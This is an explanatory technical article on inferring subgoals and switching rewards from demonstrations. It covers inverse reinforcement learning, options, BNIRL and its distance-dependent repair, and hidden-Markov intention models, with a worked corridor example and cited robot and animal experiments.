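# Inferring subgoals and hierarchical task structure from demonstrations

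## What a subgoal explanation adds to a single reward function

Subgoal inference is the attempt to identify, from a recording of a task, the intermediate aims that the person, animal or machine performing it pursued, and their order. Researchers call the recording a demonstration and the performer the demonstrator. Much of the work extends inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a single reward function, a score for situations and actions, under which the demonstrator's behavior makes sense. A single function often fits long tasks poorly. For example, a courier on a delivery round may pass the same corner twice, turning left the first time and right the second because the next address has changed, and a fixed score for corners and turns cannot favor both.

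### Rewards, policies and Q-values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of sets of states S and actions A, a reward R, a discount factor γ and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward is likewise Markovian if it does not depend on anything that happened earlier.

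A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return adds them up, counting later ones for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step and for 0.81 on the third. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible from then on:

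$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

IRL runs this machinery backward. The observer has the MDP without its reward, plus a demonstration D, and wants the R behind it. That takes an assumption about how rewards turn into behavior, and the usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

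At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Multiplying the action probabilities along the demonstration gives P(D|R), up to a factor that does not depend on R. Bayesian IRL methods then weigh each candidate R by P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)P(R), where P(R) is the probability assigned to R before seeing the demonstration. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) builds on one such method.

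Two weaknesses matter later. The first is that the parameter β has no natural unit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, although the task has not become any easier. The second is that many rewards fit any given behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the clearest example, a constant reward, under which any behavior is optimal.

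### A walk that no fixed policy explains well

Take a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5. The demonstrator starts in cell 3, walks to 5, then walks back to 1. The moves are right, right, left, left, left, left. (In cell 5 the only way out is left, and the walk ends on reaching cell 1.)

The demonstrator leaves cell 3 once to the right and once to the left, and does the same in cell 4. If a fixed policy goes right in cell 3 with probability p, the two visits to that cell contribute a factor of p(1 − p) to the probability of the run, which is at most 1/4. Cell 4 contributes another factor of at most 1/4. So no fixed policy can give the run a probability above 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and one that always takes the same action in the same cell gives it zero. The bound covers every Markovian reward at every β and every γ, because the Boltzmann rule turns each such reward into a fixed policy.

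Now suppose the demonstrator has two goals in succession, cell 5 and then cell 1, with a reward of 1 for reaching whichever goal is active. With γ = 0.9 and cell 5 active, going right from cell 4 has a Q-value of 1. Going left first takes two extra steps, so its Q-value is 0.81. At β = 20, the Boltzmann rule gives "right" a probability of 0.978, and the same calculation applies to the other steps.

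| Cell | Move | Best fixed policy | Active goal | Probability given that goal, β = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | right | 0.5 | 5 | 0.968 |
| 4 | right | 0.5 | 5 | 0.978 |
| 5 | left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.956 |
| 3 | left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.968 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Whole run | | 0.0625 | | 0.86 |

As β rises, the last figure approaches 1, so two goals explain the walk without error. But the comparison is not yet fair, because an observer who can add goals freely can explain any walk by giving each of the six steps its own goal, the neighboring cell. A posterior calculation over goals and switch points corrects for this by penalizing the extra goal and the choice of where to switch.

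Fitting one reward to such data often causes no visible problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that any fixed policy that gives every action some probability is optimal under some reward, provided the objective includes a bonus for randomness. In the corridor, a single reward can therefore fit the data, but it describes a walker who tosses a coin in cells 3 and 4 and has no particular destination.

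Requiring every observed move to be strictly optimal is no better. Right and left must then both be optimal in cells 3 and 4, which makes pacing between those cells forever optimal too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) warns that when behavior consists of successive subgoals, as in many animal experiments, solving directly for one reward is likely to return zero everywhere. It proposes splitting the data into segments and estimating a reward for each, which helps only if someone knows where to split.

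In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a similar but more general limit. Their example is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, one per direction. But any Markovian reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go up in one cell and left in the next, so no such reward picks out exactly those four. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, some sets could not be expressed. Their theorem is about which instructions a reward can convey, not about recovering goals from recordings, but it shows that a suitable Markovian reward does not always exist.

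### Options, skills and subgoals

The standard way to represent a purposeful stretch of behavior is as an option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines as a triple (I, π, ω). I is the set of states where the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and ω(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. The literature usually writes β for the stopping function, but the choice rule already uses β. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for temporally extended actions.

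The corridor walk needs two options. One can start in any of cells 1 to 4 and moves right until it stops at 5. The other can start in any of cells 2 to 5 and moves left until it stops at 1. Each option has a fixed policy, but running them in sequence does not produce a single fixed policy, because the move in cell 4 depends on which option is running. Sutton and colleagues observe more generally that a policy that selects multi-step options is unlikely to be Markovian at the level of individual actions, even if every option in it is.

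A subgoal, unlike an option, is a state or condition that the observer thinks the demonstrator is trying to reach during part of the task, here cell 5. Sutton and colleagues expressed subgoals as values for stopping in particular states. For an option meant to lead out of a room through one hallway, they assigned 1 to that hallway and 0 to the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the option's policy. They assumed that somebody supplies the subgoals and left open where they come from, and one way to get them is to infer them from demonstrations.

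"Skill" is a looser term. Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used it informally for behavior that extends over time. In work on demonstrations, it usually means a reusable policy learned from segments of recordings, sometimes without explicit rules for when the policy starts and stops.

A reward that is active for part of a task is more general than a subgoal because it need not specify a destination. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, fitted switching rewards to the behavior of mice in a labyrinth. Of the three rewards they recovered, one led to the water port and another led home. The third corresponded to exploration and had no dominant target.

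It matters whether a method returns skills or subgoals. If the corridor between cells 4 and 5 is bricked up and another route is opened, an agent following the skill "move right until the end" will hit the bricks, but a planner can still use the subgoal "cell 5" to find the new route. Sheng and colleagues prefer rewards to skills partly because rewards carry over when the dynamics change. But their method needs a known or estimated model of how actions change the state, whereas a skill can be copied from recorded states and actions without one.

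### Adding memory to the state

Another way to repair the single-reward account, without any change of goal, is to enlarge the state to include the relevant past. In the corridor, the state needs only one extra bit, which records whether the demonstrator has been to cell 5. The five cells become ten states, and the reward is 1 for arriving at cell 1 with the bit on. From cell 3 with the bit off, the best plan is to walk to cell 5 and then to cell 1, as the demonstrator did. The reward is Markovian again because the state now includes the history it depends on.

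Topper and colleagues search for the reward machine that best explains the demonstration. A reward machine is a small finite-state device that changes state as it receives labels such as "coffee" or "office", and its reward depends on its state. Pairing each state of the MDP with each state of the machine gives a larger but ordinary MDP. In one of their gridworlds, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without hitting decorations, so entering the office is rewarded only if the robot is carrying coffee. A policy trained on the inferred machine earned an average of 0.68 per episode, against 0.55 for the deliberately noisy demonstrator. Memoryless IRL does badly on tasks like this; Topper and colleagues cite earlier work by Memarian and colleagues in which it often found no reward.

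The grids were small, and Topper and colleagues gave the algorithm the machine's number of states, three or four, in advance. There were still millions of candidate machines.

Adding memory to the state quickly increases the number of states. A courier delivering ten parcels in any order needs to know which ones remain, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities for every street corner. If the order is fixed, a counter from 0 to 10 is enough, but the observer must know that the order is fixed. Recording the raw history avoids having to guess what is relevant, but it adds even more states. Sheng and colleagues calculate that in the mouse labyrinth, using the last two positions as the state raises the count from 127 to 16,129. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

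The two repairs are formally similar. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as a kind of memory within the agent's state, and "which goal is active" is the same kind of memory. Šošić and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their subgoal models. When the observer knows the missing context, subgoals attached to an enlarged state can describe the same behavior as subgoals attached to moments in time. In practice, the repairs differ in how much the observer must specify beforehand.

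### When one fixed policy is enough

An observer cannot always infer subgoals from someone's moves. For example, a person who walks right from cell 1 to cell 5 makes the same four moves whether or not cell 3 was a subgoal.

Even a detour does not by itself prove that the demonstrator's goals changed. Šošić and colleagues analyzed a demonstration on a 20-by-20 grid in which the demonstrator visits intermediate targets on a roundabout route past a wall. Their temporal model, which assigns subgoals to moments, split the run into three phases. Their spatial model, which assigns subgoals to cells, also found three subgoals but combined them into one fixed policy, in which each region of the grid has its own subgoal.

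Even a fixed policy can produce a closed loop. The same group recorded people guiding a robot arm by hand past a series of markers and back to the start. The spatial model captured the cycle, although standard IRL with a reward on states alone fails on this sort of periodic task. A reward that also depends on the action can produce such behavior, but it needs many separate entries. The argument for subgoals here is that they describe the behavior more briefly, which is a weaker claim than the one the corridor example supports.

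Stronger evidence comes from a demonstrator who returns to the same state and takes a different action. If the demonstrator is rational and knows the environment, Šošić and colleagues allow two explanations: either the reward changed, or the demonstrator was responding to something that the observer's state leaves out. A fallible demonstrator may also have made a mistake. In the corridor, a mistake is still plausible after one walk, when the bound is 0.0625. If the demonstrator repeats the same walk ten times, the bound falls to 0.0625¹⁰, about one in a trillion, and error is no longer credible. Telling a changed reward from an incomplete state requires other evidence.

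### What the inferred structure is for

Imitation is the most common use of inferred subgoals. A robot that has inferred "reach the cup, then reach the shelf" can plan its own path to each one from starting positions the demonstration never covered.

Šošić and colleagues tested their spatial model on random environments with 100 states and 10 actions. When only a few states carried reward, the subgoal methods needed very little data to reconstruct good policies, while methods that fit a single reward function or copy the policy directly needed more. The spatial model also provides an uncertainty estimate for each state, which a learner can use to request the next demonstration where it would help most.

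When helping someone, the current subgoal often matters more than the final one. A helper who sees the corridor walker head right should open a door near cell 5, even if the walker will eventually end up in cell 1.

Subgoal explanations need the most care when they are used to learn what people value. In the two-goal account of the walk, reaching cell 5 earns its own reward. In the memory account, the only reward comes at cell 1 and depends on having visited cell 5. Both accounts fit the same moves, but cell 5 is a terminal goal, valued for itself, in the first and an instrumental goal, pursued only for what it leads to, in the second.

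## Inferring an unknown number of subgoals with Bayesian nonparametric models

The two-goal account of the corridor walk took both goals as given, but an observer who has only the recording must infer how many subgoals there were, where they were and which moves served each one. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) introduced a method, now known as BNIRL, that infers all of this together. "Nonparametric" here means that the model allows any number of subgoals instead of fixing the number beforehand. Its prior favors small numbers, so it infers many subgoals only when the data support them.

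*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a similar prior to group whole trajectories, which suits a collection of recordings from people with different aims. BNIRL also divides up a single recording.

### One reward spike per subgoal

In BNIRL, a subgoal g is a single state, and its reward function is a positive constant in that state and zero everywhere else. One such reward function cannot describe a complicated task, but a series of them often can. This restriction also keeps the search small, because there is only one candidate per state, whereas most IRL methods search a continuous space of reward functions.

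The recording consists of N state-action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ). BNIRL gives each pair a label zᵢ, which identifies the subgoal behind that action. According to the model, each action arises in three steps:

1. The demonstrator picks a label, either one already in use or a new one.
2. If the label is new, its subgoal comes from a prior distribution P(g) over states.
3. The demonstrator chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, using the Q-values for that subgoal's reward.

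The rule for picking labels is the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from a picture of customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each newcomer tends to join a crowded table but occasionally starts an empty one. Here the customers are state-action pairs and the tables are subgoals:

$$P(z_i = k \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_k}{i-1+\alpha} & \text{if } k \text{ already has } n_k \text{ pairs} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{i-1+\alpha} & \text{if } k \text{ is new} \end{cases}$$

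The concentration parameter α controls how readily new subgoals appear. (Michini and How write it as η and use α for the reliability parameter, which is β here.) With α = 1, the second pair gets a new label with probability 1/2 and the tenth with probability 1/10. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) uses the same process to model human observers, but each of its clusters is a whole sequence of subgoals.

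Multiplying these probabilities gives the prior for a complete labeling with K clusters:

$$P(z) = \frac{\alpha^K \prod_{k=1}^{K} (n_k - 1)!}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+N-1)}$$

Only the sizes of the clusters appear in this formula. It makes no difference which pairs are in which cluster, or in what order they occurred. The joint distribution is then the product of the label prior, the subgoal prior and the action probabilities:

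$$P(a, z, g \mid s) = P(z) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(g_k) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i \mid s_i, g_{z_i})$$

### Sampling the labels

Computing the posterior exactly would mean adding up every way of grouping the data. There are 203 ways to group six moves and over 50 trillion ways to group twenty. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling instead, which starts from some guess and repeatedly redraws one unknown while holding all the others fixed. The two kinds of unknown, labels and subgoals, have these conditional distributions:

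$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{rest}) \propto n_k^{(-i)}\, P(a_i \mid s_i, g_k)$$

$$P(g_k = g \mid \text{rest}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i:\, z_i = k} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Here n with the superscript (−i) counts the other pairs in cluster k, and α takes its place when the label is new. (The paper prints a sum in the second formula, but its own joint distribution implies a product.)

Suppose the sampler has assigned all six corridor moves to a goal at cell 1, and each move heads toward its goal with probability 0.9. The sampler redraws the label of the first move, which went right from cell 3. The existing label has five other moves, but moving right leads away from cell 1, so its weight is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If α = 1 and the prior proposes cell 5 as the goal for a new label, that label's weight is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The move therefore gets the new label with probability 0.9/1.4, or 64%. Over many sweeps, the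 share of time the sampler spends on each configuration approaches that configuration's posterior probability.

Michini and How save a good deal of work by allowing only visited states as subgoals. This assumes that the demonstrator reached every subgoal eventually, though not necessarily by the best route. BNIRL can then compute the Q-values for each candidate once, before sampling begins. (Read strictly, the rule would exclude cell 1 in the corridor, because the walk ends there without another action. In the paper's grids, the demonstrator can choose to stay put, so a final state can also become a candidate.)

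### How many goals did the corridor walker have?

As before, each move heads toward the current goal with probability 0.9. The forced move out of cell 5 contributes equally to both explanations below, so it cancels out when they are compared. If the walker's only goal was cell 1, the first two moves were mistakes, and the run has probability 0.1² × 0.9⁴ = 0.00656. If the goals were cell 5 and then cell 1, there were no mistakes, and the probability is 0.9⁶ = 0.531, which is 81 times as high.

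The prior favors a single goal. With α = 1, it gives probability 1/6 to putting all six moves in one cluster and 1/120 to the required split into two and four, a ratio of 20 to 1. The extra goal also needs a location, and a uniform choice among five cells divides the odds for two goals by another 5. Those odds are therefore 81/(20 × 5) = 0.81, slightly in favor of one goal and two mistakes.

| Identical runs | Likelihood ratio for two goals | Prior ratio for one cluster | Cost of locating the extra goal | Odds for two goals |
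| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81 | 20 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 74,256 | 5 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 | 43.5 |

The same calculation penalizes giving each step its own goal, which could explain any walk. Six separate goals fit the moves no better than two and are 3,750 times less probable under the prior.

These odds compare only two configurations. The full posterior sums over every grouping and every choice of goals, and could give a different result. Even so, the comparison shows that the inferred number of subgoals depends partly on the prior. Doubling α doubles the odds in each row, which is enough to change which configuration is favored for a single walk.

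The walker's assumed reliability can matter even more. If each move heads toward the goal with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the odds for two goals after one walk rise from 0.81 to 98, because two mistakes are much less likely.

Michini's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (2013), found a similar dependence with a radio-controlled car. He used a version of BNIRL for continuous motion, and the driver deliberately made right turns of three different radii, so the correct number of subgoals was known. With β below 10, the method found one subgoal. Between 10 and 60 it found about three, and above 60 it found more, because it treated noise in the driving as intentional. Michini reports that the concentration parameter α made little difference. This is plausible for a long recording, since each new subgoal contributes only one factor of α but every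 action contributes to the likelihood.

Michini also suggested using the method to measure skill. If the driver had been trying to make the same turn every time, the value of β at which a second subgoal appears would indicate how clumsy the attempts were. The same recording could therefore show three intended turns or one turn done badly, and choosing between these interpretations requires knowing something about the driver.

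### BNIRL on three grids

Michini and How tested BNIRL with simulated demonstrators on 20-by-20 grids, where each move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn. BNIRL found all three locations, and the accuracy of its action predictions levelled off after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations, the subgoal labels were still uncertain for some actions that were consistent with more than one subgoal.

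In the second test, a single reward function generated the data, as ordinary IRL assumes. BNIRL performed about as well as three standard methods despite using the wrong model. In the third test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals and returned to the start. BNIRL recovered all four locations, including the start, while the standard methods never converged to a good fit.

The loop is good evidence that BNIRL can handle a task for which a single state-based reward fails. It is weaker evidence that BNIRL finds real subgoals, because the simulated demonstrator headed for one state at a time, just as the model assumes.

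### Labels that ignore time and place

Šošić and colleagues identified several faults in BNIRL, most of which follow from its prior over labels. The prior depends only on cluster sizes, so it gives the same probability to grouping the first two corridor moves together as to grouping the first with the fourth, and only the likelihood distinguishes the two groupings. A person watching the walk would assume that neighboring moves usually serve the same goal. BNIRL's prior does not include this assumption, so BNIRL can easily label a slip as a new intention.

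This also explains why the odds in the table rise so slowly. Each extra run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 81, but it eventually multiplies the opposing prior ratio by about 46, because the prior treats every move as a new choice of label even though the walker changed goals only once per run.

BNIRL also does not exploit the consistency of a demonstrator whose aims never change, because it can still assign two visits to the same state to different subgoals.

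The prior causes a more serious problem when BNIRL is used for prediction. Suppose it has correctly assigned two corridor moves to cell 5 and four to cell 1. With α = 1, it predicts that the next move will serve cell 5 with probability 2/7, cell 1 with probability 4/7 and some new goal with probability 1/7, whichever cell the walker is in. Michini and How proposed a formula for choosing the subgoal from the current state, but Šošić and colleagues showed that its result does not depend on the state.

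*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning From Demonstration* (Michini, Walsh and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem with the waypoint method, which converts the subgoals into options after BNIRL has found them. The method sets where each option may start and stop based on distances to the subgoals and the order in which the demonstrator reached them. In the corridor, the result would be an option for walking to cell 5 followed by one for walking to cell 1.

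The waypoint method can imitate a demonstration, but it runs after the labels are assigned, so it cannot correct bad ones. It also needs a measure of distance between states, which is easy to define for positions in a room but not for abstract states, and a consistent order of events, so it cannot use isolated state-action pairs or several trajectories that do not line up.

The order of the subgoals makes sense only if the demonstrator reached them or came close. Restricting subgoals to visited states ensures this but can produce more subgoals than necessary. If the demonstrator approaches the same destination from different sides in two recordings and stops short of it both times, BNIRL needs two subgoals, even though one at the destination would explain both recordings.

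### Subgoals drawn to walls and corners

A separate fault comes from the Boltzmann rule. In BNIRL's model, the demonstrator collects the reward on every step spent at the subgoal. On a noisy grid, an agent has fewer ways to drift off a subgoal in a corner than one in the open, so it collects the reward more often there. This raises the Q-values of all actions elsewhere on the grid by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising β. The demonstrator then appears more reliable, and well-chosen moves become more probable, just because the proposed subgoal is in a corner.

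Šošić and colleagues illustrated this with a short path going straight up a grid. The natural guesses for the subgoal are states above the path, near its center line. BNIRL's posterior also put a lot of weight on the top edge and the corners, although nothing in the path suggested them.

Discounting adds a bias toward nearby goals. In the corridor at β = 20, the probability of a correct move was 0.978 when the goal was one step away but 0.956 when it was three steps away. A posterior computed from these probabilities therefore tends to place subgoals near the end of the recording, even if the recording stopped before the demonstrator reached the goal.

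### The repair

Šošić and colleagues call their revised method distance-dependent BNIRL, or ddBNIRL. It begins by rescaling the Q-values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a|g) = \frac{Q^*(s,a|g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g)}{\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g) - \min_{a'} Q^*(s,a'|g)}$$

Action probabilities are then proportional to exp(βQ•). Multiplying the reward or adding a constant to it no longer changes these probabilities, and the best action is always e^β times as probable as the worst. In the corridor, where an interior cell offers only two moves, β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 gives the better move a probability of 0.9, however far away the goal is.

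In the test with the upward path, rescaling made the posterior favor edges and corners much less and spread it along the path's continuation. However, the rescaled model assumes that a demonstrator is as reliable when two actions differ slightly in value as when one of them is disastrous.

The second change replaces the prior over labels. In a distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, items do not choose tables. Each item i chooses another item j to link to, or links to itself, with probabilities

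$$P(c_i = j) \propto \begin{cases} \nu & \text{if } i = j \\ f(\Delta_{ij}) & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

where Δᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j and f decreases with distance. Items connected by a chain of links form a cluster and share a subgoal. A higher self-link weight ν tends to produce more clusters.

In a simplified version for the corridor, each move can link only to itself or to the move before it, with equal weight. Every cluster is then an unbroken stretch of the walk, so only 32 of the 203 possible groupings remain, all equally probable. This removes the prior ratio of 20 and leaves only the factor of 5 for locating the extra goal, so the odds for two goals after one walk rise from 0.81 to 81/5 = 16.2.

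The new prior groups moves better, but the modeler must still choose the weight of a self-link, and that choice influences the number of subgoals. If a self-link has only a tenth of the weight of a link to the previous move, the odds fall to 1.62.

ddBNIRL comes in the temporal and spatial variants introduced earlier. The temporal variant links state-action pairs that are close in time, so it expects the demonstrator to pursue a subgoal for a while before changing to another. Hidden Markov models also capture this persistence, but they must estimate how often each subgoal follows another.

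The spatial variant links states instead of moments. It also assigns subgoals to states the demonstrator never visited, which lets the model make predictions there. It measures distance as the expected number of steps from one state to another, which can be computed from plans already made. Adding a small constant to f lets distant regions share a subgoal. On the corridor walk, the spatial variant would have to treat one of the two moves in cell 4 as a mistake, because a state cannot have two subgoals.

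The links also make sampling more efficient, because changing one link in ddBNIRL can split a cluster or merge two, whereas BNIRL relabels one pair at a time.

### How much the repair helps

Šošić and colleagues took their example, a roundabout route past a wall, from Michini and How's first test. Both variants of their method divided the route into smoother segments than BNIRL did. For the part of the route around the right end of the wall, the posterior was spread over a large area above the wall, because a subgoal almost anywhere in that area would have required the same detour. BNIRL reports a single location there, which suggests more certainty than the data justify.

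In their test on random environments, the simulated demonstrator chose the best action 90% of the time, and each trajectory had ten steps. They compared BNIRL, spatial ddBNIRL, and a version of BNIRL that assigned each state to the subgoal of the nearest demonstrated pair only after inference had finished.

All the subgoal methods did well with sparse rewards. As rewards became denser, both versions of BNIRL deteriorated sharply, while ddBNIRL still outperformed every other method, including standard IRL. Over 100 repetitions, using distance during inference worked clearly better than using it only afterwards, so taking location into account improves the clusters as well as providing a rule for new states.

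The hand-guided cycle past the markers was one of eight tasks the group recorded on a KUKA robot arm. Others had crossing paths and repeated strokes. The researchers recorded the arm tip's position on a plane, reduced the data to five samples per second and divided the plane into 1 cm squares. They then segmented the recordings by hand and took the end of each segment as the true subgoal.

In most tasks, the median distance between temporal ddBNIRL's inferred subgoals and the hand-labeled ones was about the width of one square. On average, its error was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's. This comparison strongly supports including time, especially since both methods used the same simplified model of the arm's motion.

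The headline figure is little help in judging whether the method divides the task at the right moments. Errors rose sharply for both methods where the hand labels changed, which the researchers attribute partly to the labels being subjective at those points. They reported medians because medians are insensitive to such outliers. The hand labels also record the researchers' interpretation of the movements, and nobody asked the people guiding the arm what they were aiming for.

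### Computational cost

All these methods must plan a route to every candidate subgoal before sampling starts. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations per pass, so ten times as many states means a hundred times as much work for each candidate. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that large state spaces and long trajectories make BNIRL's likelihood slow to compute.

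Michini and How report that, on their second grid, BNIRL took 15.3 seconds to set up and then 0.21 seconds per iteration. The three standard methods took about half a second to set up but between 1.16 and 3.27 seconds per iteration, because they solved the planning problem again each time. In total, BNIRL needed 17.4 seconds, against 16.9 for the fastest standard method and 344 for Bayesian IRL. But Michini explains in his thesis that he chose the example so that BNIRL and the fastest method would take about equally long. BNIRL compares better on short recordings with many subgoals and worse on long recordings with only one.

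After planning, one sweep of ddBNIRL takes on the order of N_g × D × K × N_c operations, where N_g is the number of candidate subgoals, D the number of data points, K the number of clusters and N_c the number of links. In the temporal variant, N_c equals D, so doubling the length of a recording requires at least four times as many operations per sweep. If every visited state is a candidate and the longer recording also visits twice as many states, the factor is eight.

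Michini's thesis describes two ways to speed up planning. The first plans only through states near the demonstration and adds others as simulated runs reach them. On grids with more than about 1,000 states, this was roughly ten times faster than full planning, and the fit was only slightly worse. The second divides the planning among processors, which is easy because each subgoal needs its own plan.

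The other shortcut avoids planning altogether. Michini, Cutler and How (2013), in *Scalable Reward Learning from Demonstration*, modified BNIRL so that it needed neither optimal values nor a division of the world into discrete states. The thesis describes the substitute, which compares the demonstrated action with the action that a simple controller would take to reach the proposed subgoal:

$$P(a_i \mid s_i, g) \propto e^{-\beta \lVert a_i - a_{\text{controller}} \rVert}$$

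If the controller always moves straight toward its target, this formula favors subgoals that lie in the direction of motion. The formula works only if the demonstrator would take a route similar to the controller's, so a straight-line controller is a poor model of someone walking around a wall.

### From hand movements to quadrotor flight

Michini tried the controller-based version on a quadrotor (a four-rotor helicopter). Even a simplified quadrotor confined to a vertical plane would need over 10¹⁰ discrete states to cover a square meter. He carried a switched-off quadrotor through a maneuver by hand while cameras recorded its motion 20 times per second. BNIRL found four subgoals, one at each corner of the path, and a second quadrotor flew through them in order. In another recording, he moved the quadrotor at random between the corners of a square, and BNIRL again found only the corners.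 For a flip, it found two subgoals, one at the bottom and one at the top, where the quadrotor was upside down.

Sampling took about three seconds in each case, and the flight paths closely followed the hand movements. The demonstrator did not need to know how to fly. But the corners were easy to identify because the direction of motion changed abruptly there, and Maske, Kieson and colleagues (2016), in *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?*, describe flying through four waypoints as a very basic test.

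They adapted BNIRL to a harder task, using a scale-model excavator to load a truck. To avoid slow sampling, they used a clustering method that creates a new subgoal whenever a point is farther than a chosen distance from all existing ones. The number of subgoals then depends on that distance, much as it depends on α and β in BNIRL. The excavator used the subgoals and the actions connecting them to instruct novices. In an experiment with 113 participants, this instruction significantly improved completion time, safety and retention, which is evidence that the subgoals were useful for teaching, whether or not the expert operators had them in mind.

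Some tasks also restrict how a demonstrator may reach a subgoal. Someone carrying a full cup to a shelf has to keep it level, and a reward for reaching the shelf does not capture this. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers each subgoal together with constraints, such as keeping an object aligned with an axis, from a single demonstration. Each constraint can apply to only part of the task, so the cup need not stay level once it is empty.

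## Inferring rewards that switch during a demonstration

BNIRL and its successors place each reward in a single state. This suits a courier travelling to specific addresses, but a mouse exploring a maze may not be heading anywhere in particular. Other methods give each phase of a demonstration a full reward function, with a value for every state and often for every action. A hidden variable, called the intention, determines which function applies at each step.

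A simpler approach assumes that each recording has one intention. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* groups whole recordings by intention, and *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps this restriction but also infers the number of groups. Neither can represent a change of intention within a recording, such as when a mouse drinks and then goes home.

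In 2014, Surana and Srivastava allowed such changes by combining IRL with a hidden Markov model, in which the next intention depends on the current one. Their "sticky" prior makes staying with the current intention more likely, which counters BNIRL's tendency to change labels too readily. The prior also doesn't fix the number of intentions in advance. In 2015, Ranchod and colleagues extended the idea with nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation (NPBRS), which lets several demonstrations share reward functions.

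Bayesian inference of this kind is slow, and Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) warn in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that it can become intractable even for moderately sized problems. Most of the later methods fix the number of intentions, K, in advance.

### The hidden Markov version

Zhu and colleagues call their method hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). Its model generates a recording in three steps:

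1. The first intention is k with probability ρₖ.
2. At each later step, intention j follows intention i with probability Λᵢⱼ.
3. The demonstrator chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, using the Q-values for the active reward.

If πₖ(a|s) is the action probability under intention k, the joint probability is

$$P(a, z \mid s) \propto \rho_{z_1} \prod_{t=2}^{n} \Lambda_{z_{t-1} z_t} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

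The Q-values for each intention depend only on that intention's reward, so the modeled demonstrator plans as if the current intention will last forever. The model therefore cannot represent a shopper who picks a store because it is on the way to the next errand.

The observer knows neither the intentions nor the rewards, so expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between estimating the two. The E-step uses the current rewards to compute the probability of each intention at each step of the demonstration. The M-step then uses these probabilities to refit the rewards and the probabilities of switching between intentions.

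The corridor walk shows one round. Suppose the current guess has two intentions, one for reaching cell 5 and one for reaching cell 1. They are equally likely at the start, each persists from one step to the next with probability 0.8, and each move heads toward the active goal with probability 0.9. For the E-step, a forward pass accumulates the evidence up to each step, a backward pass accumulates the evidence after it, and their product gives these probabilities:

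| Cell | Move | Probability that cell 5 is the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | right | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.93 |
| 5 | left (forced) | 0.49 |
| 4 | left | 0.06 |
| 3 | left | 0.02 |
| 2 | left | 0.03 |

The forced move fits both goals equally well, so the boundary could fall on either side of it.

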